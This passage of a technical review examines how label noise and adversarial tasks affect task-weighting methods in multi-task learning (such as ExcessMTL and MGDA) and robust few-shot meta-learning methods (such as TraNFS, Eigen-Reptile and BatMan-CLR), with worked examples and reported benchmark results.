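In real training the losses would fall. Once both tasks reached their lowest possible losses, the loss-driven rule would keep shifting weight to task 1, because its loss of 0.5 would still be larger than the other task's loss of 0. Both excess risks would be zero, so the excess-risk rule would leave the weights unchanged.

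### How four weighting methods respond to noise

He and colleagues examine four weighting methods published between 2018 and 2021, and explain how noise misleads each one.

| Method | What it measures | Effect of label noise |
|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | The loss of each task, so as to reduce the largest | The noisy task's loss stays high, so its weight keeps growing |
| GradNorm | Gradient sizes, and the ratio of each task's current loss to its initial loss | The ratio stays high, which looks like insufficient training |
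| MGDA | The weighted combination of task gradients with the smallest length | Noisy tasks tend to have flatter losses and smaller gradients, which this rule favours |
| IMTL | The combination that has an equal projection on every task's gradient | The noisy gradient influences the direction of the update as much as a clean one |

In the linear model from the previous section, flipping 20% of a task's labels at random shrinks its encoder gradient to 36% of its original length. If this task is paired with a clean one whose gradient has that original length and points the same way, MGDA gives the noisy task all the weight, because the shortest weighted average of the two gradients is the noisy gradient alone. IMTL weights the two tasks in inverse proportion to their gradient lengths, so the noisy task gets a weight of 0.74. If the gradients are at right angles, the noisy task gets 0.89 from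 MGDA and still 0.74 from IMTL.

When a task's labels are completely random, its average gradient vanishes once its head has fitted those labels. MGDA can then reach a combined gradient of length zero by giving that task all the weight, and the encoder stops learning from the clean task.

He et al. saw a similar pattern in a two-task experiment where 80% of one task's labels were noisy. GroupDRO and GradNorm quickly moved substantial weight to the noisy task. MGDA and IMTL gave it more weight at first and later settled near equal weights. Accuracy on the clean task suffered under all four methods.

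Uncertainty weighting, an older method, moves weight the other way. *Parameter-Efficient Subspace Decoupling ViT for Mitigating Multi-Task Negative Transfer in Histological Scoring* (2026) uses it to grade three signs of liver disease in tissue images, partly because the three differ in label noise. The method learns a noise variance σ_k² for each task and minimises

$$\sum_k\left(\frac{1}{2\sigma_k^2}L_k+\frac12\log\sigma_k^2\right)$$

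For a fixed loss, the best σ_k² equals L_k, so the task's weight is 1/(2L_k). In the two-task example, the noisy task would get a third of the total weight and the clean task two thirds. But a clean task that the model has not yet learned also has a high loss, so the rule lowers its weight too.

*Dynamic weight averaging* (DWA) instead raises the weights of tasks whose losses fall slowly. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Multi-Task Bioacoustic Classification of Bird Species* (2026) describes both DWA and uncertainty weighting as ways to avoid choosing weights by hand. However, once a noisy task's loss can fall no further, DWA would tend to raise the task's weight, while uncertainty weighting would tend to lower it.

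### Estimating how far a task is from its floor

ExcessMTL, the method that He and colleagues propose, gives more weight to tasks with more left to learn. Write R_k(θ) for the expected loss of a model θ on task k, θ̄ for the best model of the chosen type, and θ* for the best model of any type. Then

$$R_k(\theta)=\underbrace{R_k(\theta)-R_k(\bar\theta)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{R_k(\bar\theta)-R_k(\theta^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{R_k(\theta^*)}_{\text{Bayes error}}$$

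The first two terms make up the excess risk, and label noise raises the third. The third term is unknown in practice, so the method estimates the excess risk from gradients.

Near the current parameters, a quadratic with gradient g and curvature matrix H approximates the loss. That quadratic has its minimum at θ − H⁻¹g, where the loss is lower by

$$\hat{\mathcal E}_k=\tfrac12\,g^\top H^{-1}g$$

For a one-parameter loss of ½h(θ − c)² + f, with floor f, the gradient is h(θ − c) and the formula gives exactly ½h(θ − c)², which does not depend on f.

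The full curvature matrix is too large to compute for a neural network. He and colleagues approximate each diagonal entry by the square root of the sum of that parameter's past squared gradients. After dropping the factor of ½, the estimate at step t is

$$\hat{\mathcal E}_k^{(t)}=\sum_j\frac{\big(g_{kj}^{(t)}\big)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\big(g_{kj}^{(\tau)}\big)^2}}$$

where j runs over the parameters of the shared encoder. Each training step then has four parts:

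1. Compute every task's gradient and estimate its excess risk.
2. Multiply each weight λ_k by exp(ηÊ_k), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
3. Update each head on its own task.
4. Update the encoder with the weighted sum of the task gradients.

When tasks use different kinds of loss, the method divides each estimate by its average over the first three passes through the data. Without this step, a task whose loss is naturally large would dominate.

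He and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the method approaches a Pareto optimal solution, one where no task can improve without another getting worse. For non-convex losses, they prove the weaker property of Pareto stationarity, meaning that some weighted average of the task gradients is zero. These guarantees alone do not protect clean tasks. A model whose gradient on the noisy task is zero is Pareto stationary regardless of how it does on the clean tasks, because the average can put all its weight on the noisy one.

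*AutoMixAlign* (2025) applies excess loss to language models trained on several kinds of preference data. It also argues that minimising the largest loss can keep training focused on a task whose loss cannot fall any further, while another task makes no progress.

### What the noise experiments found

He et al. added noise to some of the tasks in four datasets and kept the test labels clean. In classification tasks, they replaced a share of the labels with classes drawn at random. In regression tasks, they added random noise with the same variance as the original labels. They varied the share of noisy labels, up to 100% in Office-Home.

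| Dataset | Tasks | Noisy tasks | Performance of equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiMNIST | Recognise two digits in one image | The bottom-right digit | Slightly worse than ExcessMTL |
| Office-Home | Recognise 65 kinds of object in four styles of image | Product images | Worse than most adaptive methods |
| NYUv2 | Label the parts of an indoor scene, estimate depth and estimate surface direction | Labelling the parts | Undertrains surface direction, even without noise |
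| SARCOS | Predict the torques at seven joints of a robot arm | The first two joints | Good |

ExcessMTL held up best on the clean tasks in all four datasets, and without noise it was competitive with the other methods. The paper shows these results as curves, not tables. On MultiMNIST, accuracy on the clean digit stayed flat under ExcessMTL as the noise rose, but fell steadily under the four other adaptive methods. In extreme cases, the weight those methods gave the clean task reached zero. On Office-Home, the same four methods failed completely when every product label was random.

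Equal weights did well on two of the four datasets. This fits the linear account, in which random errors do not bias the encoder, so equal weighting may need little correction. Much of the damage under the other adaptive methods came from the extra weight they gave to the noisy task.

The advantage of ExcessMTL can come from the clean task having more loss for training to remove. On a ten-digit task, a model that guesses every digit with equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of 2.30. With clean labels, training can remove all of it. If random digits replace 80% of the labels, the lowest achievable loss is about 2.17, so training can remove only 0.13. The clean task therefore gains weight early, as He and colleagues observed on MultiMNIST. Dividing each excess risk by its initial value would cancel this early advantage, because both tasks would begin at 1. Any advantage would then depend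 on how quickly the two values fall.

The method can also fail if a large network memorises the wrong labels, because the loss on the noisy task then no longer appears to have a floor. He and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, on the three datasets where their networks were large enough to memorise labels.

Having some clean labels for every task did not solve the problem for MOML, a rival method that applies MGDA's weighting rule to a validation set. He and colleagues set aside 20% of the Office-Home training data as a clean validation set and added noise to the rest. MOML did worse than MGDA at low noise levels and only slightly better at high ones. Clean validation labels can show that a task needs improvement, but increasing the task's weight then gives more weight to its noisy training labels.

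*Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* (2025) tested noisy labels in segmentation, depth and surface direction tasks at once. The joint model's overall score fell from −3.21 to −19.69, where lower is worse. Separate models trained on noisy labels scored −17.46, so sharing did not cause most of the fall. With noisy labels, the joint model scored 43.3 on segmentation, compared with 48.2 for the separate models, but made slightly smaller errors on the other two tasks. The paper found no clear sign that noise makes the imbalance between tasks worse.

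Recent comparisons of weighting methods mostly address problems other than mislabelled tasks. *NTKMTL* (2025), for example, compares its own method with 20 baselines, including MGDA and a version of IMTL but not ExcessMTL, on standard vision and chemistry benchmarks. The 2024 experiments by He and colleagues remain the most direct test of noise confined to some tasks, but they used small networks and covered only methods published by 2021.

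### Tasks that never converge

The noise in those experiments was random. A model can learn to reproduce systematic errors, so the lowest achievable loss on them can be zero, and excess risk does not identify them. An attacker can exploit the same weakness with a task that is learnable on its own but needs features the other tasks do not use. If the encoder lacks the capacity to represent those features, the task stays far from convergence and keeps gaining weight.

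The estimate above shows how this could happen. Suppose the clean task's gradient starts at 1 and halves at every step, while the attacker's stays at 1. Over ten steps, the estimated excess risks add up to about 1.3 for the clean task and 5.0 for the attacker's. With η = 1, the attacker's task ends with 98% of the weight. The estimate for the attacker's task shrinks at each step as the sum of its past squared gradients grows, but the running total still grows without limit.

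ExcessMTL aims to minimise the largest excess risk of any task, so a single task can influence the encoder as much as many tasks together. The next table uses the earlier linear model, in which clean tasks have coefficients (1, 0) and the encoder has a single feature. It compares the encoder learned with equal weighting to the one that minimises the largest excess risk. Each percentage is the share of its signal that a clean task loses.

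| Labels of the bad tasks | Coefficients | Loss with equal weights, 5% of tasks bad | Loss when minimising the largest excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% flipped at random | (0.6, 0) | 0% | 0% |
| Second measurement added | (1, 1) | 0.3% | 20% |
| Only the second measurement | (0, 1) | 0% | 50% |

The last column would be the same with one bad task among a thousand. In the bottom row, the encoder has to lie halfway between the two measurements to give both kinds of task the same excess risk. Rescaling the labels to unit variance reduces the 20% to 14.6% but does not change the 50%. Actual training would only approximate these solutions. A wider encoder would reduce the conflict but, as already described, tasks would share less.

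### Weighting tasks by what they have in common

Wu and colleagues proposed a rule that depends on agreement between tasks. It applies when all tasks have the same inputs X and differ only in their labels y_k, as when one set of X-rays has labels for several diseases. The rule has three steps:

1. For each task, compute the label–feature product Xᵀy_k, which records how strongly each input measurement goes with the labels.
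2. Find the r main directions of these products across all tasks, using a singular value decomposition.
3. Set each task's weight to the length of its product's projection onto those directions.

With isotropic inputs, the product is proportional to the task's coefficients. The table applies the rule with r = 1 to two clean tasks, each with coefficients (1, 0), and a third task.

| Labels of the third task | Its coefficients | Weight of each clean task | Weight of the third task |
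|---|---|---|---|
| 20% flipped at random | (0.6, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Only the second measurement | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Second measurement added | (1, 1) | 0.92 | 1.31 |
| Only the second measurement, times 1.5 | (0, 1.5) | 0 | 1.5 |

The rule works well in the first two rows, where it lowers the weight of the randomly mislabelled task and removes the task that shares nothing with the others. In the third row it makes things worse, because the bad task is partly aligned with the main direction and has larger labels. The encoder turns by 27.4 degrees instead of 22.5, and each clean task loses 21% of its signal instead of 14.6%. In the last row, the bad task sets the main direction because its labels are larger, and the clean tasks get no weight. Rescaling the labels first would prevent this last failure as long as most tasks are clean. Methods that filter task gradients also look for directions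 in which a few tasks stand out, but they have guarantees against arbitrary data.

Wu and colleagues tested the rule on ChestX-ray14, which contains 112,120 X-rays labelled for 14 diseases. Without added noise, the rule raised the average area under the curve by 0.4 percentage points over equal weights and by 0.1 over uncertainty weighting. In the noise test described earlier, which used 10 pairs of diseases and a tenth of the images, it beat uncertainty weighting by 0.4 points. These gains are small, and the rule does not directly apply to hospitals with different patients, because their inputs differ.

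### A scheduler trained on clean tasks

In meta-training, a method can leave noisy tasks out of a batch instead of lowering their weights. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-learning with an Adaptive Task Scheduler*, trained a small network called ATS to choose the tasks. For each candidate task, ATS receives two numbers:

- The query loss, measured after the model has adapted to the support set.
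- The gradient similarity, which is the inner product of the support-set and query-set gradients before adaptation.

A high query loss can mean that the task is hard or that its labels are wrong. If the support and query gradients also disagree, wrong labels are the more likely cause. The one-parameter MAML example from the first section shows what query loss and gradient disagreement can detect.

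| Wrong labels | Query loss after adaptation | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 1 |
| Support set only | 1.125 | −1 |
| Query set only | 1.125 | −1 |
| Both sets | 0.125 | 1 |

When the support and query sets contain the same error, the task looks exactly like a clean one at a starting point of 0. Once training has moved the starting point towards the correct answer, the task has a high query loss and a high gradient similarity, which is how Yao and colleagues characterise a truly hard task.

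ATS learns which combinations are useful from a separate set of clean validation tasks. Each training iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw a pool of candidate tasks and compute the two numbers for each.
2. Sample a batch of tasks according to the probabilities that ATS assigns.
3. Take one trial step on that batch and measure the resulting model's accuracy on validation tasks.
4. Update ATS by REINFORCE, a method that makes choices more likely if they led to above-average accuracy.
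5. Sample a new batch with the updated ATS, and use it to train the actual model.

MOML uses clean labels to balance the tasks, while ATS uses clean validation tasks to check whether training on a batch improved the model. If an attacker could also alter the validation tasks, ATS could learn to choose harmful training tasks more often.

Yao and colleagues tested ATS on miniImageNet with 60% of the training tasks noisy. They flipped labels in the support sets and left the query sets clean. For a fair comparison, they also fine-tuned the other methods on the validation tasks.

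| Method | Accuracy, one example per class | Accuracy, five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 41.7% | 55.8% |
| Self-paced learning, which starts with low-loss tasks | 42.1% | 56.2% |
| Fixed ranking by similarity divided by loss | 42.8% | 57.9% |
| ATS with query loss only | 42.5% | 56.7% |
| ATS with gradient similarity only | 42.3% | 56.7% |
| ATS with both | 44.2% | 59.5% |

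The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.7 to 0.8 points, so the gains of 2.5 and 3.7 points over uniform sampling are clear. With five examples per class, the fixed ranking achieved over half of the gain without a trained scheduler. With one example per class, the accuracy of ATS fell from 45.6% to 42.2% as the share of noisy tasks rose from 20% to 80%.

The other test used drug data, where each task is to predict how strongly compounds act on one protein. In some tasks, faulty measurement had given every compound the same value. Yao and colleagues added more noise to all the training tasks. The squared correlation between predicted and actual activity exceeded 0.3 on 31 of 100 test proteins with ATS, compared with 21 with uniform sampling.

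These scores come from a small four-layer image network and are now mainly of historical interest. The tests also leave out query-set errors, which should do the most harm in MAML. ATS takes more computation than uniform sampling. It only chooses between whole tasks, so it does not handle individual wrong labels inside a chosen task, which methods such as Eigen-Reptile address.

### Worst-case training or outlier rejection

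Some meta-learning methods deliberately concentrate on the tasks that ATS would avoid. *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2020) introduced TR-MAML, which replaces MAML's average over tasks with the maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_k\ L_k^Q(\theta_k')$$

The paper tested this on fitting sine curves, with 100 training tasks and 490 test tasks. During training, TR-MAML performed worse than MAML on average but better in the worst case. On the test tasks, which had a different distribution, it beat MAML on the hardest tasks and nearly matched it on average. Such training is useful when rare tasks are important and correctly labelled. But if a task's query labels are random, its loss stays high, so training on the maximum task loss keeps selecting it.

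The conflict is hard to avoid, because an unusual task and a bad one can have the same data. Suppose most hospitals' diagnoses depend on the first measurement, but one children's hospital's depend on the second. In the linear model, that hospital's task has coefficients (0, 1), the same as the attacker's task above. Worst-case training would make the encoder fit this hospital better and the others worse, while the rule of Wu and colleagues would give its task no weight. Which is right depends on whether the hospital's labels are correct, and that cannot be determined from the labels alone.

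Yao and colleagues found that the better policy can change with the data. When 60% of the tasks were noisy, ATS favoured tasks with low query loss. When they instead kept the labels clean but reduced the number of training classes from 64 to 16, ATS favoured tasks with high query loss. Hard tasks were valuable in that setting because there were fewer tasks to learn from. In both cases, ATS learned which policy worked from the clean validation tasks.

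More data per task may not replace such outside information. *When More Data Doesn't Help* proves that a learner cannot always adapt to unknown relations between tasks, even with unlimited data for each task. It extends the result to settings with less severe label noise, where learning a single task is easier.

A compromise is to train on a fixed share of all tasks, chosen as the worst ones, instead of the single worst task. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation*, describe this as tail-risk minimisation, with worst-case training as its extreme. If 5% of all tasks are bad and training uses the worst 20%, bad tasks can make up a quarter of the training weight. In the linear model with bad coefficients of (1, 1), each clean task would then lose about 8% of its signal, compared with 20% under worst-case training on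 excess risk and 0.3% under equal weights.

Wang and colleagues' method trains a second network to generate hard tasks, and limits how far the distribution of those tasks can move from the original one. The network generates the settings that define a task, such as the height and phase of a sine curve. When those settings determine the correct labels, as they do for a sine curve, a generated task can be hard without being mislabelled. Worst-case training is much safer on such tasks than on tasks collected from hospitals or other outside sources, where a high loss may come from wrong labels.

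## Mislabelled examples in meta-training and in adaptation

Task weights apply to whole tasks, so they cannot separate correct labels from wrong ones within a task. A few-shot task may have three accidental errors among its 25 support labels, and discarding the task would also discard the 22 correct ones. The damage from a wrong label depends on whether it is in the support set or the query set of a meta-training task, or in the support set of a new task at adaptation.

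### One wrong label in three places

Suppose an annotator labels a photograph of a wolf as a husky, and the model is a prototypical network, which averages each class's support images into a prototype.

When a wolf photograph labelled as a husky is in the support set during meta-training, its features enter the average for huskies and pull the husky prototype away from real huskies. The query labels are correct, and training reduces their loss by changing the encoder so that the prototype moves back towards real huskies. Part of that change brings the wolf's features closer to those of huskies. The effect is diluted because the photograph supplies only one fifth of the average.

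**Query set, meta-training.** A mislabelled query image leaves the prototypes correct but gives the loss the wrong target. If a wolf is labelled as a husky, training pulls its features directly towards the husky prototype and away from the wolf prototype. If two classes have prototypes a distance d apart and a query image lies at its true class's prototype, the usual loss gives the image a gradient e^(d²) times as large when it is mislabelled as when it is labelled correctly. The ratio is 2.7 at d = 1 and 55 at d = 2. An encoder that already separates the classes well therefore gets strong gradients from wrong query labels and only weak ones from correct labels.

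In a prototype-based method, a mislabelled support example during adaptation leaves the encoder intact and shifts only the new task's prototypes. Correcting the label repairs them without retraining. MAML also changes the encoder during adaptation, but only in a copy made for that task.

The first two kinds of error affect every later task, while the third affects one task, though often severely, because each label has so much influence.

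### How far one image moves a prototype

Let the encoder map every image of class A to the point a and every image of class B to the point b, at a distance d. If one of the five images in class A's support set really belongs to B, the prototype is

$$p_A=\frac{4a+b}{5}=a+\frac{b-a}{5}$$

A's prototype has moved 20% of the way to class B. If B's prototype is correct, the boundary between the two classes shifts from 0.5d to 0.6d, measured from a, and the model assigns some images of B to A. With two images of B mislabelled as A, the boundary shifts to 0.7d. If the classes exchange one image each, the boundary stays at 0.5d, but the prototypes are only 0.6d apart, so ordinary variation among the support images tilts the boundary more easily.

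The source of the wrong images also matters. *Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels* (Liang, Rangrej and colleagues, 2022) tested prototypical networks on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks with two wrong images in every class. The next table lists their accuracies with a margin calculated for five equally distant classes. For an image at the centre of its class, the margin is its squared distance to the closest wrong prototype minus its squared distance to its own class's prototype, in units of d².

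| The two wrong images in each class | Margin | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 68.3% |
| From classes outside the task | 0.6 | 57.1% |
| From other classes in the task, at random (margin for two different classes) | 0.4 | 51.4% |
| Both from the same other class in the task | 0.2 | 47.8% |

Mislabelled images from outside the task mostly move a prototype in a harmless direction, whereas two from the same competing class move it directly towards that class.

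When Liang and colleagues removed the wrong images from each class, leaving three correct ones, accuracy was 62.6%. So with random errors inside the task, about 6 of the 17 points of accuracy lost come from having fewer correct images, and the other 11 come from the wrong ones.

### Swapping labels in the support set

Bennequin (2019), in *Meta-learning algorithms for Few-Shot Computer Vision*, compared six learners on new 5-way 5-shot tasks with wrong support labels. Four were meta-learners:

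- Prototypical networks.
- Matching networks, which compare a query image with every support image.
- Relation networks, which learn the measure of similarity.
- MAML.

The other two were ordinary classifiers, which keep a pretrained encoder fixed and train a new output layer on the support set. All six trained with unaltered labels on miniImageNet or a dataset of bird photographs.

Each swap exchanges the labels of two images from different, randomly chosen classes, so every class keeps five images. Bennequin applied 0, 3, 6 or 10 swaps to each of 600 tasks. Later swaps can pick the same image again, so ten swaps can produce fewer than 20 wrong labels. If each swap goes by the current labels, the expected number of wrong labels out of 25 is about 5 after three swaps, 9 after six and 13 after ten.

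Accuracy fell sharply for every learner as the number of swaps increased. Bennequin plots the results and reports that most models still reached 35% after ten swaps, where guessing would give 20%. Prototypical and relation networks lost slightly less accuracy than the others, which he attributes to their averaging of each class's features.

That difference is weak evidence for a ranking. Bennequin trained the same prototypical network eight times and tested the copies on identical tasks with correct labels. Their accuracies ranged from 74.2% to 76.0%, so he cautions against reading much into gaps of a few points between learners. Liang and colleagues' later results only partly support this caution. With 40% of the support labels wrong at random, MAML lost 20.7 points of accuracy and prototypical networks lost 16.9, while matching networks and one of the ordinary classifiers lost about 16.0.

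Bennequin also tried two changes to meta-training. Training on tasks with ten classes instead of five raised accuracy but did not make the models more robust. Adding label swaps to the meta-training support sets lowered accuracy on correctly labelled tasks and gave no clear benefit on mislabelled ones. An averaging rule cannot learn to ignore suspicious images, even when its training data includes many labelling errors.

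### Weighing support images against each other

Replacing the average with the median, the point with the smallest total distance to the five images, raised accuracy only from 62.4% to 63.2% in Liang and colleagues' experiments with one wrong image per class. Weighting each image by its similarity to the others in its class did about as well as the median. In the calculation above, with four images at a and one at b, the median would stay exactly at a. It probably helped much less in the experiments because real images of one class are scattered widely, so a wrong image does not stand out.

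Liang and colleagues therefore trained a model to do the weighing. TraNFS uses a transformer, a network whose attention layers compare every item in a sequence with every other. It works in four steps:

1. A fixed encoder turns the 25 support images into feature vectors.
2. The model adds a code to each vector for the class its label names, and one extra item per class to hold that class's prototype.
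3. The transformer's layers compare all the items. In the example that Liang and colleagues plot, the first layer roughly averages each class, and later layers reduce the weight of mislabelled images.
4. The outputs for the five extra items are the prototypes, and each query image goes to the nearest one.

Training combines three losses. The first measures errors on the query images, the second measures the distance between each prototype and the average of the correctly labelled images, and the third measures whether the model can identify the wrong labels. The last two require knowing which labels are wrong, so Liang and colleagues start from clean data and mislabel some of it themselves.

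The table gives accuracy on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks with random errors from within the task.

| Method | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 63.3% | 53.3% | 42.6% | 31.0% |
| Prototypical network | 68.3% | 62.4% | 51.4% | 38.3% |
| Median prototype | 68.5% | 63.2% | 51.9% | 39.3% |
| TraNFS | 68.5% | 65.1% | 56.7% | 42.6% |
| Wrong images removed | 68.2% | 66.1% | 62.6% | 56.9% |

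With 40% of the images mislabelled, TraNFS closes nearly half of the gap between a plain prototypical network and one with the mislabelled images removed. With 60% mislabelled, it closes less than a quarter. It also gains 6.2 points when both mislabelled images come from the same other class. When the wrong images come from outside the task, it beats simple similarity weighting by less than one point.

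The mix of errors in meta-training mattered. Liang and colleagues trained versions of TraNFS with different shares of wrong support labels and kept all query labels correct.

| Wrong labels in meta-training | Accuracy, none wrong | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | 63.6% | 52.9% | 39.2% |
| 20% | 68.7% | 64.9% | 55.8% | 41.7% |
| 40% | 67.4% | 64.0% | 55.7% | 41.6% |
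| 60% | 50.4% | 48.3% | 43.1% | 35.4% |
| Mix of 0, 20 and 40% | 68.9% | 65.1% | 56.7% | 42.7% |
| Mix of 0, 20, 40 and 60% | 67.6% | 63.8% | 54.8% | 41.3% |

The mix of 0, 20 and 40% gave the best results overall and barely reduced performance on clean tasks. Training at 60% alone hurt performance even on tasks with 60% wrong labels. At that rate, each class has two correctly labelled images and three mislabelled ones from three different classes, so the training tasks are hard and contain little information about the true class.

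Liang and colleagues found that the same kind of noisy training did not help ordinary mean and median prototypes, which agrees with Bennequin's earlier finding. Adding label errors in meta-training seems to help only if the model has a trainable component that can learn to discount them.

### Errors that reach the encoder

Wrong labels in meta-training can damage the encoder, but how much depends on the training method. In *Is Meta-Learning Out?*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared MAML with ordinary training, in which one classifier learns all the training classes at once. They also included ANIL, a variant of MAML that adapts only the head. The tasks were 5-way 1-shot.

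| Training method | Omniglot, 0% / 15% / 30% wrong | miniImageNet, 0% / 15% / 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 94.5 / 82.4 / 64.7 | 47.0 / 38.9 / 29.7 |
| ANIL | 94.4 / 91.7 / 80.6 | 46.8 / 41.7 / 37.5 |
| MAML | 94.5 / 91.6 / 80.7 | 46.8 / 41.6 / 37.5 |

Guan and colleagues also measured how much each layer's features changed from one pass through the data to the next. With 15% wrong labels on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, all layers of the ordinary classifier became less stable. In MAML and ANIL, the instability was mainly in the head, and the encoder layers remained stable. This resembles the linear account, in which a task's head absorbs part of the error. But stable features are not necessarily correct, since an encoder can settle on a distorted solution. Accuracy still fell by nine points or more with 30% wrong labels.

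### Following the main direction of the inner loop

Reptile is more exposed to wrong labels than MAML because it has no separate query set. It moves the starting parameters towards those reached at the end of the inner loop, so a wrong label in the last batch directly affects the update. *Robust Meta-learning with Sampling Noise and Label Noise via Eigen-Reptile* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proposed using the whole inner-loop path instead.

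Eigen-Reptile records the parameters w₁, …, w_n after each of the n inner steps. It then finds the unit vector e along which those points vary most, the leading eigenvector of

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i-\bar w)(w_i-\bar w)^\top$$

where w̄ is the average of the points. With d parameters, S has d × d entries, far too many for a neural network. The method instead solves the same problem for an n × n matrix, which is tiny when n is 7, and converts the answer back. It chooses the sign of e to agree with the general direction of travel. For one task, the update is

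$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\beta\,\nu\,\zeta\,e,\qquad \nu=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(w_{i+1}-w_i)^\top e,\qquad \zeta=\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_m\lambda_m}$$

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of S, and the sum in the denominator runs over all of them. The sum in ν collapses to (w_n − w₁)ᵀe, the distance travelled along the main direction. The factor ζ shortens the update when the path wanders.

Chen and colleagues argue that correct labels push the parameters in a consistent direction, while wrong labels scatter them. If the scatter is equally strong in every direction and unrelated to the parameters' path, it adds the same amount to every eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. But this holds only on average, and an inner loop gives only seven points.

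A two-parameter example shows that a wrong label can throw the main direction off more than Reptile's. The inner loop takes five steps of length 1, four in the correct direction and one sideways because of a wrong label. Reptile's direction is 14.0 degrees off whichever step is wrong, because the end point is the same. The main direction is only 10.9 degrees off if the last step is wrong, but 21.0 degrees off if the third step is wrong and later batches do not undo the shift. Averaged over all five positions of the wrong step, it is 12.8 degrees off, a small improvement on Reptile.

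Wrong labels can dominate the main direction once they are common, so Chen and colleagues added a selection step called introspective self-paced learning (ISPL). For each task, ISPL trains two preliminary models on random samples of the data and averages their losses on each example. It then drops examples whose average loss exceeds a threshold that falls as training continues. The supporting theorem assumes that dropping these examples lowers the total variance and the variance due to wrong labels by the same amount, which is nearly the same as assuming that the dropped examples are the mislabelled ones.

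Chen and colleagues tested the method on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks with label errors only in meta-training. "Scattered" errors relabel an example as any other class at random, and "one-way" errors always relabel examples of a given class as the same other class.

| Wrong labels in meta-training | Reptile | Eigen-Reptile | Eigen-Reptile with ISPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 47.9% | 47.3% |
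| 10%, scattered | 46.1% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| 20%, scattered | 43.5% | 45.0% | 45.5% |
| 50%, scattered | 23.3% | 27.2% | 28.7% |
| 10%, one-way | 47.3% | 47.4% | 47.2% |
| 20%, one-way | 45.5% | 46.5% | 46.8% |
| 50%, one-way | 42.0% | 42.3% | 43.7% |

The paper's headline gain of 22.93% on corrupted data is relative. Accuracy rises 5.35 points, from 23.3% to 28.7%, and both figures are close to the 20% expected from guessing. At moderate corruption rates, the gain is one or two points. ISPL slightly lowers accuracy when all labels are correct, because any example it discards is then correct.

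One-way errors did much less harm here than scattered ones, whereas Liang and colleagues found the reverse at adaptation. Chen and colleagues explain that the same confusion recurs in every task, so the model can still learn something useful from it. The final test also uses new classes with correct labels, so confusing two training classes does not directly reduce test accuracy.

### Replacing the labels with a contrastive task

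Galjaard, Birke and colleagues (2023), in *BATMAN-CLR*, put errors in both the support and query sets of meta-training and made much less use of the labels. For a 5-way task, their method works as follows:

1. Draw one image from each of the five labelled classes.
2. Make two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it. The two copies certainly belong to the same true class, even if the label is wrong.
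3. Train the encoder with a contrastive loss, which draws the copies of one image together and pushes the copies of different images apart.
4. To learn a new task, add an output layer with all its weights at zero and train in the ordinary way on the labelled support set.

Steps 1 and 2 alone are called Man sampling, and BatMan combines several such draws in one training step. The labels are now used only to pick five images that are likely to come from different true classes. If two of them come from the same class, the loss wrongly pushes them apart, but this is rare when there are many classes. With 64 training classes and 60% of labels wrong at random, five images drawn this way have five different true classes about 87% of the time, compared with 85% for images picked without labels. The paper's formula for this probability cannot be right, because it equals N! for N classes at any error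 rate.

The next table shows accuracy on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks with correct labels at adaptation. First-order MAML and iMAML are cheaper approximations of MAML.

| Learner | Ordinary training, 0% / 30% / 60% wrong | With BatMan, 0% / 30% / 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reptile | 54.2 / 27.8 / 24.6 | 53.2 / 52.8 / 52.1 |
| Eigen-Reptile | 58.7 / 44.8 / 24.8 | 50.9 / 50.5 / 50.5 |
| First-order MAML | 52.2 / 37.1 / 28.2 | 51.5 / 51.2 / 51.5 |
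| iMAML | 53.9 / 45.5 / 20.0 | 50.4 / 50.5 / 50.4 |

Unprotected learners lost between 24 and 34 points at 60%, while protected ones lost at most 1.1. On CifarFS, another set of small photographs, the protected learners lost between 1.3 and 2.5 points. The loss of up to 42% that the abstract reports for unprotected learners is relative.

When the labels are correct, the protection lowers performance by about one point for Reptile and first-order MAML, 3.5 points for iMAML and 7.8 points for Eigen-Reptile. A team with reliable labels would therefore do better to use them.

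These results are also a separate test of Eigen-Reptile, whose advantage depends heavily on the dataset and the error rate. With 30% of labels wrong, it beat Reptile by 17 points on miniImageNet, a far larger gain than Chen and colleagues reported, but at 60% the two were level. On CifarFS at 60%, it was the most accurate unprotected learner, by 0.9 points.

Galjaard and colleagues also trained without any labels, building each task from five random images and altered copies of them. On CifarFS, first-order MAML reached 52.8% this way, compared with 64.8% for BatMan with 60% of its labels wrong. The wrong labels contained almost no usable information, so most of the 12-point difference must come from something else. Galjaard and colleagues attribute it to the larger number of different classes and images in each BatMan training step. In another comparison, the choice of sampling method mattered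 more in the outer loop than in the inner loop, which fits the larger role of the query set.

### What each method needs to be correct

The three defences protect different stages, so their accuracies do not form a ranking.

| | Eigen-Reptile with ISPL | BatMan-CLR | TraNFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where labels may be wrong | Meta-training | Support and query sets in meta-training | Support set at adaptation |
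| What must be correct | Most of each task's labels, and the labels at adaptation | The labels at adaptation | All labels in meta-training, before the designers add errors |
| Errors tested | Scattered and one-way, up to 50% | Scattered, up to 60% | Scattered, from one rival class, and images from outside the task, up to 60% |
| Main weakness | Errors that shift the path consistently | Loses accuracy when labels are correct | Fails when the true class is no longer the largest group in its support set |

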